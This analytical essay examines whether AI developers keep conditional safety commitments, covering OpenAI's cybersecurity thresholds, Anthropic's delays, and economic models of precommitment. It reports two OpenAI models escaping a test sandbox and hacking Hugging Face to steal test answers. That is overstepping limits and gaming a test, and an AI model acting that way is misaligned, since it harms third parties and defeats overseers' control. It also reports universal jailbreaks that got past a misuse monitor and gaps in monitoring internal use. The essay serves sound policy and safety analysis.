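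OpenAI applied the same caution to hacking, which led to an argument. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as the first to reach High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of serious software flaws. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model could do this, but it was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests. It solved 80 per cent of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor.

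*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a High rating in cybersecurity requires OpenAI to tighten its security, prevent misuse by users, help other organisations defend themselves, and guard against the model acting deceptively when staff use it heavily for internal research.

OpenAI put safeguards against misuse in place. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and asked frequent users of the model's riskier abilities to prove their identity. It is less clear whether these safeguards were strong enough. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the monitor and found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours. It obtained forbidden help on 78 per cent of a set of test requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable,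 partly because it could still detect and ban the accounts responsible.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. If so, OpenAI may have broken a Californian law, SB 53, which penalises large developers for not following their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The state's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation.

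OpenAI had already given its defence in the system card it published with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High cybersecurity model used internally needed these safeguards. It had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

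The critics' reading of the published text is better, since OpenAI conceded that it still had to make its own interpretation explicit. OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was also thin, because it admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. In the same document, it wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours.

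OpenAI applied two standards of proof to the same model. It could not rule out High hacking ability, so it added safeguards. It could not measure autonomy well either, but it treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to act. The difference matches which safeguards it had ready. OpenAI acknowledged that it reviewed its models' internal activity only after the fact, and that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. The commitment took effect only in part under the framework's published wording, although under OpenAI's interpretation the condition for the missing safeguards was never met.

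### Hugging Face, Astra and the promise to halt

The missing protection mattered in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a closed test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June.

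OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If that is right, the company knew how to build the protection but had not applied it to its own research. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models could use tools. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, pointed out that the models had worked on their own for days, which made it hard to argue again that they lacked long-range autonomy.

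Outside experts also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the framework's top level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

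OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. Calvin and Johnston thought the models appeared to qualify, although Johnston conceded that the flaws the models used might not cover every level of severity, as the first condition requires. One breach also falls short of the "many" systems in that condition. The second condition fits the incident better, but whether the models met it depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and how new the attack was. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. It later called a different model the first it had designated Critical, which implies that it never gave that rating to either model in the breach.

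That other model was Astra, which was still in development and had no part in the breach. OpenAI's announcements give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the breach in July | Paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements |
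| 18 August | Kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and announced that it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

OpenAI considered reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, among its riskiest because they combine a capable model with tools and network access. Before resuming them, the company isolated them more thoroughly and extended its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

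OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for both decisions of 1 September. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks, which supported the Critical rating. It also refused 91.5 per cent of a set of jailbreak requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then gave both models very hard or impossible tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding system, as in the July breach. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did.

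Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first by a leading AI developer. The slowdown was a greater sacrifice for OpenAI than any filter had been, and the company acted before it was certain. This is the best evidence so far that a promise to halt can have some effect.

OpenAI stopped only the work that failed its new requirements and continued the rest, including smaller training runs under stricter controls. If the promise meant that all work on Astra had to stop, OpenAI kept it only in part. The wording also allows a much weaker reading, because the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" adequate standards. OpenAI listed stricter controls on the day it announced its suspicion, so it could argue that it did more than the framework required.

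The cause of the delay is also uncertain. The two-week pause followed the breach and came before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Astra. OpenAI had just let its models attack another business, which gave it plenty of other reasons to slow down. The later restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the framework influenced its decisions. OpenAI restarted the large run 21 days after announcing its suspicion.

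### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level so that it can start responding earlier. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind responded by testing its models more often and speeding up work on safeguards. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company released it with extra protections as a precaution. An early alert is useful for safeguards that take months to build, but the alert alone obliges the company to do very little.

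The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about when the public could learn of such results. Google opened the model to users in March 2025 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later, which critics found thin, and a fuller version in late April. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model beforehand, and that full documentation would come with general availability. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the promises it made in Seoul.

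For about five weeks, people outside Google could use the model but could not check whether it had reached any threshold. They also could not have known whether Google had carried out a stronger response if one was needed. The late document doesn't mean that safeguards were late, and Google had a duty to publish it whether or not the model was dangerous.

### Small slips and scorecards

Much smaller failures show up when a company checks its own compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and listed four:

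- it finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline;
- it replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required;
- some of its tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts;
- in one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the promised sixfold safety margin.

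Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk to its models' safety. That is easy to believe about the three-day delay in testing, but the weak testing methods are more worrying because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability can miss a crossed threshold. The company began tracking those gaps in its methods, but it resolved the late testing by extending the interval between tests to six months.

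Anthropic made these slips when its promises were still fairly easy to keep, and the list contains only those it noticed and chose to publish. They are modest evidence that even a developer that takes its policy seriously won't follow every clause. Publishing them counts in Anthropic's favour, because outsiders would probably not have discovered the missing techniques on their own.

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as safety testing, the security of model weights and public reporting, which makes it possible to compare them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently,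 agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored nothing. (One passage of the study gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it describes are consistent with 17.)

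A zero in this study may mean that a company broke its promise or that it did not disclose what it had done. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and some also keep their tests private. Zhang and colleagues write, for example, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results.

High scores can also mislead. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, but half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and many of those earned their marks without doing anything. Conditional promises have the same problem, because every company keeps its promise by doing nothing until a model reaches the threshold. A scorecard compiled before then can show whether a company wrote the promise down and started preparing, but not whether it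 will respond.

This limitation applies more strongly to the tally of Seoul signatories. Eight of the twenty had published no framework by December 2025, and they probably have no response prepared, since they haven't written down a threshold. The other twelve signatories' frameworks are weaker evidence of readiness, because writing a framework is much easier than building the safeguards it describes.

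Even so, a company's good record on ordinary promises should raise our estimate that it will keep its conditional ones, because companies that are careful at one step tend to be careful at the others. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. Most of the companies most likely to cross a dangerous threshold soon are forum members, so the overall average probably understates their reliability. But OpenAI scored 83 per cent, and the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex and the breach at Hugging Face still happened.

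### Responses that do not exist yet

Some promised responses could not have taken effect on time because the developer had not defined them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, it determined, as its policy required, that the model did not need ASL-4 protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from the time of the ASL-3 activation, accused the company of retreating from its earlier pledges. In February 2026 Anthropic still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

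It was reasonable for Anthropic to leave the higher levels vague at first, because in 2023 its models were essentially chatbots and it was hard to design protections for models several generations away. But a company that leaves a response undefined has to write it when the threshold is already close and a product is waiting. OpenAI was in that position with Astra. Its framework required it to stop until it had specified safeguards for Critical models, so it was setting the standard and trying to meet it during the same few weeks.

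Anthropic had a response ready for one of its higher thresholds, the ability to automate the work of entry-level AI researchers. It had promised that if a model reached this threshold, it would identify the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident about this. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. A written assessment is among the easiest responses to prepare early, and Anthropic could produce one without settling whether the model had met the condition.

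Strong security is at the other extreme. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop the most important operations of the world's most capable state hackers. According to Anthropic, RAND's report describes this level as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic cited this assessment when explaining why a company might be unable to meet the requirements of Anthropic's higher safety levels on its own.

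Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. If a company makes continuing conditional on an impossible safeguard, it has in effect promised to stop while that safeguard remains impossible. Its readiness then depends on whether it can sustain a long halt and whether a government will help end the halt.

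## The cost of keeping a commitment while competitors continue

A developer that recognises its model has reached a threshold, and is able to stop, may still decide that it would lose too much by stopping. It has to keep its promise to delay when the model is nearly ready, customers are waiting, and rivals are at most a few months behind. Since the 1970s, economists have studied promises that become unattractive when the time comes to keep them, mainly those made by governments and central banks.

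### Why a sincere promise can fail

In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem now called time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this, so they build despite the announcement, and the government pays for the dams.

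The government may have meant what it announced, but the announcement was useful only for influencing the builders. Once they have built, keeping to it only leaves the houses to flood. A developer's promise to pause is partly like this. While the threshold is far off, the promise reassures employees, customers and regulators, and may encourage rivals to make a similar one. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the developer has already had most of those benefits and still has to accept the delay. Unlike leaving the houses to flood, though, a pause also prevents harm, so the developer still has some reason to keep its word.

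Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers often do better by following rules that are hard to change than by choosing the best action each time. Such a rule is a precommitment, a step taken now to restrict one's later choices. A safety framework is a weak precommitment because the company that wrote it can edit it.

### When an escape clause helps

A rule with no exceptions is also hard to believe if keeping it would sometimes be ruinous. People expect whoever made the rule to break it at those times, and they don't know what will happen afterwards. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann modelled a government that hands control of inflation to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can still overrule the banker, but it loses something by doing so. After a small economic shock, the government would lose more than it gained by overruling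 the banker, so the banker follows the strict policy. After a very large shock, the government would gain more than it lost, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

Lohmann showed that the best cost of overruling a commitment is above zero but finite. Suppose a promise has an escape clause, and keeping the promise usually costs 50 but costs 2,000 in a rare emergency. If using the clause costs nothing, the promiser will use it every time and the promise is empty. If using it costs 300, the promiser will keep the promise in ordinary times and set it aside in the emergency. Outsiders can then believe the promise in ordinary times, because they know it doesn't require the promiser to bear the cost of 2,000 in an emergency.

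Britain adopted a rule of this kind in 1844, when a law capped the banknotes that the Bank of England could issue without gold behind them. In the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government let the Bank exceed the cap if it charged borrowers a high interest rate, and the cap applied again afterwards. In 1847 and 1866, the announcement calmed the panic before the Bank needed to exceed the cap.

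An escape clause works only if the emergency it covers is rare and visible to outsiders, and if using the clause hurts the developer. AI developers usually make an exception for a rival going ahead without safeguards, which may not be rare. When several companies are months apart, it is normal to have a careless rival close behind. A clause that covers this would cancel the promise in the situation where people most want it kept.

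### A condition for honouring a delay

A simple inequality brings the main costs together. A developer that cares about its own gains and losses will honour a delay of *d* weeks if

d(π + (1 − a)s) ≤ q(R + F) + H

The left side is what the developer loses by delaying. Each week, it forgoes a profit of π. It also loses a week of its lead, worth s, unless its rivals stop too, which happens with probability a. The right side is what the developer loses by breaking its promise. If someone notices the breach, which happens with probability q, the developer loses R in reputation and pays a fine of F. H is the harm to itself that the developer expects to avoid by waiting, such as lawsuits or an attack on its systems.

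This example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, for a six-week delay: π = 50, s = 100, q = 0.5, R = 600, F = 1 and H = 200. The fine is about the size of those in current American state laws.

| | Rivals unlikely to stop (a = 0.1) | Rivals likely to stop (a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit forgone | 300 | 300 |
| Expected loss of lead | 540 | 60 |
| Total cost of the delay | 840 | 360 |
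| Cost of breaking the promise | 500.5 | 500.5 |
| Result | Broken | Kept |

The developer is equally careful in both columns, which differ only in what it expects its rivals to do. With these figures, it keeps the promise if it thinks its rivals are at least 67 per cent likely to stop.

Better detection alone would not make the developer keep the promise in the first column. Even if outsiders were certain to notice a breach, breaking the promise would cost 801, less than the 840 cost of keeping it. If only the fine changed, it would have to rise from 1 to 680. The developer would also keep the promise if the delay were shorter, up to about three and a half weeks if rivals were unlikely to stop and about eight weeks if they were likely to.

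The same figures show why the promise looked good at the start. Suppose it brought the developer 300 in goodwill, and the developer saw a one in five chance that it would ever have to delay while its rivals continued. The expected cost, after subtracting the harm avoided, was then only 0.2 × (840 − 200) = 128. By the time the threshold is reached, the developer has already received the 300 and faces the full cost.

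If two such developers reach the threshold together, each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A developer that is certain its rival will stop keeps its promise and pays 300 for the delay. If it is certain its rival will continue, keeping the promise would cost it 900, so it continues too. Both stopping and both continuing are therefore stable outcomes, and the companies could end up with either. But if the forgone profit exceeds about 83 a week, each developer would prefer to continue whatever the other did, and trust between them would no longer be enough to make them stop.

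### What the condition leaves out

The figures are invented, so the inequality can show the direction of each factor's effect but cannot predict what a particular company will do. It also treats the length of the delay as known, but a developer that promises to stop until its safeguards are adequate doesn't know whether that will take three weeks or a year.

The value of a week's lead isn't constant either. If AI is speeding up AI research, a company loses more progress by delaying a week than it used to, and one that expects whichever firm automates research first to stay ahead permanently would set s very high. H also depends on rivals. If they are about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's delay prevents less harm, so it matters even more whether they stop too.

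Other omitted factors make a delay more likely. Executives may care about people outside the company, and employees can object or resign. Customers and investors may reward caution, which would offset some of the cost of delaying. A company also has options between keeping and breaking its commitment, such as releasing the model with weaker filters or using an escape clause to avoid most of the damage to its reputation.

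The developer's largest omission is the harm to everyone else. It counts only the 200 in losses that it expects to avoid for itself. If other people stood to lose 2,000, the six-week delay would be well worthwhile for the world, even if rivals were unlikely to stop.

### How the frameworks treat rivals

Anthropic has twice changed its exception concerning rivals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI compare the versions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a similar clause.

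| Framework | What a rival has to do | What the developer may do | What it owes in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | Scale up so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its own restrictions | Consult governments first |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate |
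| OpenAI (2025) | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Nothing | Continue under its own plans, with a delay promised only in two situations | Explain the decision in a Risk Report, with approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals |

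Version 1 comes closest to Lohmann's escape clause, because it describes an extreme and rare emergency. Version 2 covers ordinary competition. It also lets Anthropic act on a forecast, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has already gone ahead. OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of the four, although OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

An exception based on what rivals are doing gives a company a reason to argue that its model adds little to the danger, even if the model adds a lot. Williams and Freund raise this problem, which is why they prefer an open change of policy to a pause commitment that a company would get out of in practice. They also point out that Anthropic put the earlier exception in a footnote and that many people read the promise to pause as binding. Readers who missed the footnote thought the promise was stronger than it was.

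Before version 3, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but could lower them if its rivals were careless. It now promises more modest ones, and will delay for the sake of stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors at that level have contained the risk. In the inequality, these are the cases in which Anthropic gives up little by delaying. A company with a clear lead loses little by waiting, and Anthropic will stop waiting once it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all the rivals are already careful, a is close to 1. Anthropic promises no delay when rivals are close and at least one of them is careless, which is the case in which it would give up more by waiting.

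Anthropic also warns that it will often not know enough to tell whether either situation applies. Its third promise is to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at a similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

### Does a careful developer's halt make the world less safe?

Anthropic gave safety, not profit, as its reason for the change. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

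In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on the argument. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well when a careful company develops it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance when anyone else does, then a careful company that stops alone makes a good outcome less likely.

The calculation assumes that the others carry on regardless. Suppose instead that a halt might persuade them to stop as well, and that a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent. If x is the chance of persuading them, the lone halt is worthwhile when

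60 + 35x > 80

which requires x to be above 57 per cent. That is a high bar for a single company. But Williams and Freund argue that a pause would be a credible signal that the company takes the risk seriously, and that it could prompt others to deal with the shared problem. Publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then releasing the model would not, in their view, have the same effect.

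The argument also assumes that the careful company improves its rivals' behaviour by staying at the front. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from the person with the strongest interest in its being true.

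Amodei concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still influence others, though less powerfully, without being in the lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), sees the second concession as a reason not to race. If Anthropic's standards are still far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, getting rivals to match them does little to make up for speeding up their work.

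Every developer can think of itself as the careful one. If they all accept the argument that a careful developer should not halt while its competitors continue, none will halt, including those whose halt would have made everyone safer.

The same argument applies to competition between the United States and China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Parrack, in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), argues that the American advantage comes less from this research lead than from having about nine times as much computing power for AI. As AI does more of the work, computing power increasingly replaces researchers and other workers, so the United States could slow down and still stay ahead. This supports a national slowdown but does little to support one by a single company, because its American rivals can buy the same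 chips.

The strength of the argument against halting depends mostly on how long the halt lasts. It is weak when a company with a lead of a few months stops for a few weeks, because the company stays ahead and can continue its safety research. It is weaker still against withholding a finished model from the public, since staff can keep studying the model. It is fairly strong against a halt of many months by one company alone. The hardest promises in the frameworks require this kind of halt, since it must last until someone invents safeguards that don't yet exist.

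### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Companies sometimes hold back a product without having promised to. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed releasing the first Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. Anthropic had no product on the market at the time, so it was giving up potential business rather than existing sales.

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a better test, because by then the company was a large business with close rivals. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their software through Project Glasswing. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical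 gain in finding flaws was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

No threshold appears to have required this, since Anthropic's policy had never included a formal one for hacking. Before February 2026 the policy listed cyber operations only as an ability under assessment, and according to Williams and Freund, version 3 removed that listing.

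Without a promise there is no breach to punish, so q(R + F) drops out and the condition becomes

d(π + (1 − a)s) ≤ H

The restriction lasted about nine weeks. Anthropic could keep using the model for its own research, and a rival was unlikely to close a seven-month gap in that time, so Anthropic probably lost almost none of its lead. At the invented profit of 50 a week, the delay cost 450. For the delay to be worthwhile, Anthropic would have had to expect at least that much harm from an immediate general release. It could plausibly have expected this, because the model could help criminals break into widely used software and Anthropic would have been blamed for selling it.

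The true cost may have been lower, because calling a model too dangerous for general sale also advertises it. The case is good evidence that Anthropic will delay a product when the danger is immediate and the delay doesn't slow its research, but much weaker evidence that the company would stop training.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a delay that did concern training. News reports disagreed about what Anthropic was delaying. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported a six-week delay to the model's public release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a delay to the release in the headline but a delay to training in the text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls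 for AI guardrails in new essay*, described a delay to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text.

Amodei's essay describes separate decisions to delay pretraining and to pause releases. In the paragraph StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". In a different passage, which Johnson quotes, he describes a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the filters against misuse improve, but doesn't say how long it will last. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

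Anthropic delayed pretraining to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved.

Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had declared its AI-research threshold met about three weeks before the delay. The two may well be connected, but the declaration alone did not oblige Anthropic to delay the model. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard that the company had recently set for itself.

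Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although the model behind this figure probably understates the effect slightly. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and existing models during the delay.

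Lifland expects more from another measure in the essay. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before letting that model help make its successors more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how much each wait would delay two milestones if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

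| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, if the 14-day rule lasts, it could shrink Anthropic's lead more than the pretraining delay, which got more attention.

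Whether the honouring condition predicts the pretraining delay depends on how much lead we estimate Anthropic would lose. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay doesn't affect models already on sale, so we can set the immediate loss of profit at zero. Amodei's description implies a loss of six weeks. Since rivals are unlikely to stop, the cost would be 6 × 0.9 × 100 = 540, far above the 200 in harm avoided, and the condition would fail to explain the delay. Lifland's description implies a loss of two and a half days and a cost of about 32, which a company would accept without having promised anything.

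Investors did not treat the delay as a loss. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. The company had been worth $1.3 trillion at its stock market debut, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. If it was still worth about that much, the rise added some $90 billion to its value. Other news could have moved the price that day, including rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. But if investors had thought the delay ruinous, the shares would probably have fallen, so the episode is some evidence that a company can delay briefly without losing its investors' support. Anthropic could also afford to wait, because its share sale had raised $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

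Outsiders cannot easily check how much work has stopped. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would expose a fake pause. That would make q fairly high for a crude deception, but not for a delay that happened to suit the company's schedule, because employees would have nothing to expose.

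### Agreed limits

The easiest way for a developer to sustain a delay is to make its rivals more likely to stop too. In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days before. But agreeing in public is easy, and on 29 November Google DeepMind was crediting self-improvement for its Gemini model's latest leap, Constantin reports.

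OpenAI made a more specific proposal on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The leading developers would agree on these limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

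This is a conditional safety commitment that several companies would make at once. If each believed the others, a would be close to 1 and the cost of waiting would fall sharply. To believe one another, they need a measure that all of them can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes it as a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. For a text of N pieces,

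perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options each time. Lower is better.

Perplexity has some of the advantages of the stopping boundary that a monitoring board uses in a medical trial. It is a single number that takes little compute to calculate, and developers can track it while a model is still in pretraining. They would have to use the same test text and a common unit, because companies divide text into pieces in different ways.

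Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures on this measure and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, can make it better at writing software or breaking into networks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep its promise by stopping pretraining, while still making its model more dangerous.

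## Changing the rule before it applies

A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise can amend it before its condition is met, which removes the protection without breaking the promise.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster modelled self-binding on Homer's Ulysses, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Writers on politics often describe constitutions as a nation binding itself in the same way. Elster largely gave up that comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Ulysses could bind himself because the ropes and the crew were beyond his control. A nation has nobody outside it to enforce its rules unless it hands power to an international body, so the people who make a rule can usually undo it. Elster added that much apparent self-binding is really an attempt to bind someone else, such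 as the next government.

Like the nation, a company's board can vote next year to drop the policy it adopts today. Amending the policy still takes time, and the company has to give a reason and face complaints. A company might accept a week's delay to avoid an embarrassing rewrite, but it probably wouldn't accept a year's delay.

### Europe's deficit limit

Governments have long written budget rules for themselves. Members of the European Union agreed in the 1990s to keep their yearly deficits below 3 per cent of national income. Germany worried about sharing a currency with neighbours that overspent, so it pushed for an enforcement procedure with deadlines and, for countries using the euro, fines.

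Germany and France then exceeded the limit in 2002, 2003 and 2004. In November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended the last formal step before sanctions. The member states' finance ministers had to decide whether to take it. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's, and several other governments expected to need leniency themselves. The recommendations failed to get the required majority. The ministers instead accepted smaller cuts than the Commission wanted and held the procedure "in abeyance".

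The European Court of Justice annulled that decision in July 2004 because the ministers had suspended the procedure in a way the rules did not provide for. But the court accepted that the ministers could lawfully stop it by failing to reach a majority for the next step.

The governments changed the rules in 2005. Previously, a country could normally claim a severe downturn only if its economy had shrunk by at least 2 per cent in a year. After the reform, any contraction or a long spell of slow growth could count. Countries also got longer deadlines and could cite more mitigating factors. The reform had a real justification, since many economists had criticised the old rules for forcing cuts during recessions, but it also came just after the two largest economies in the euro area had exceeded the limit.

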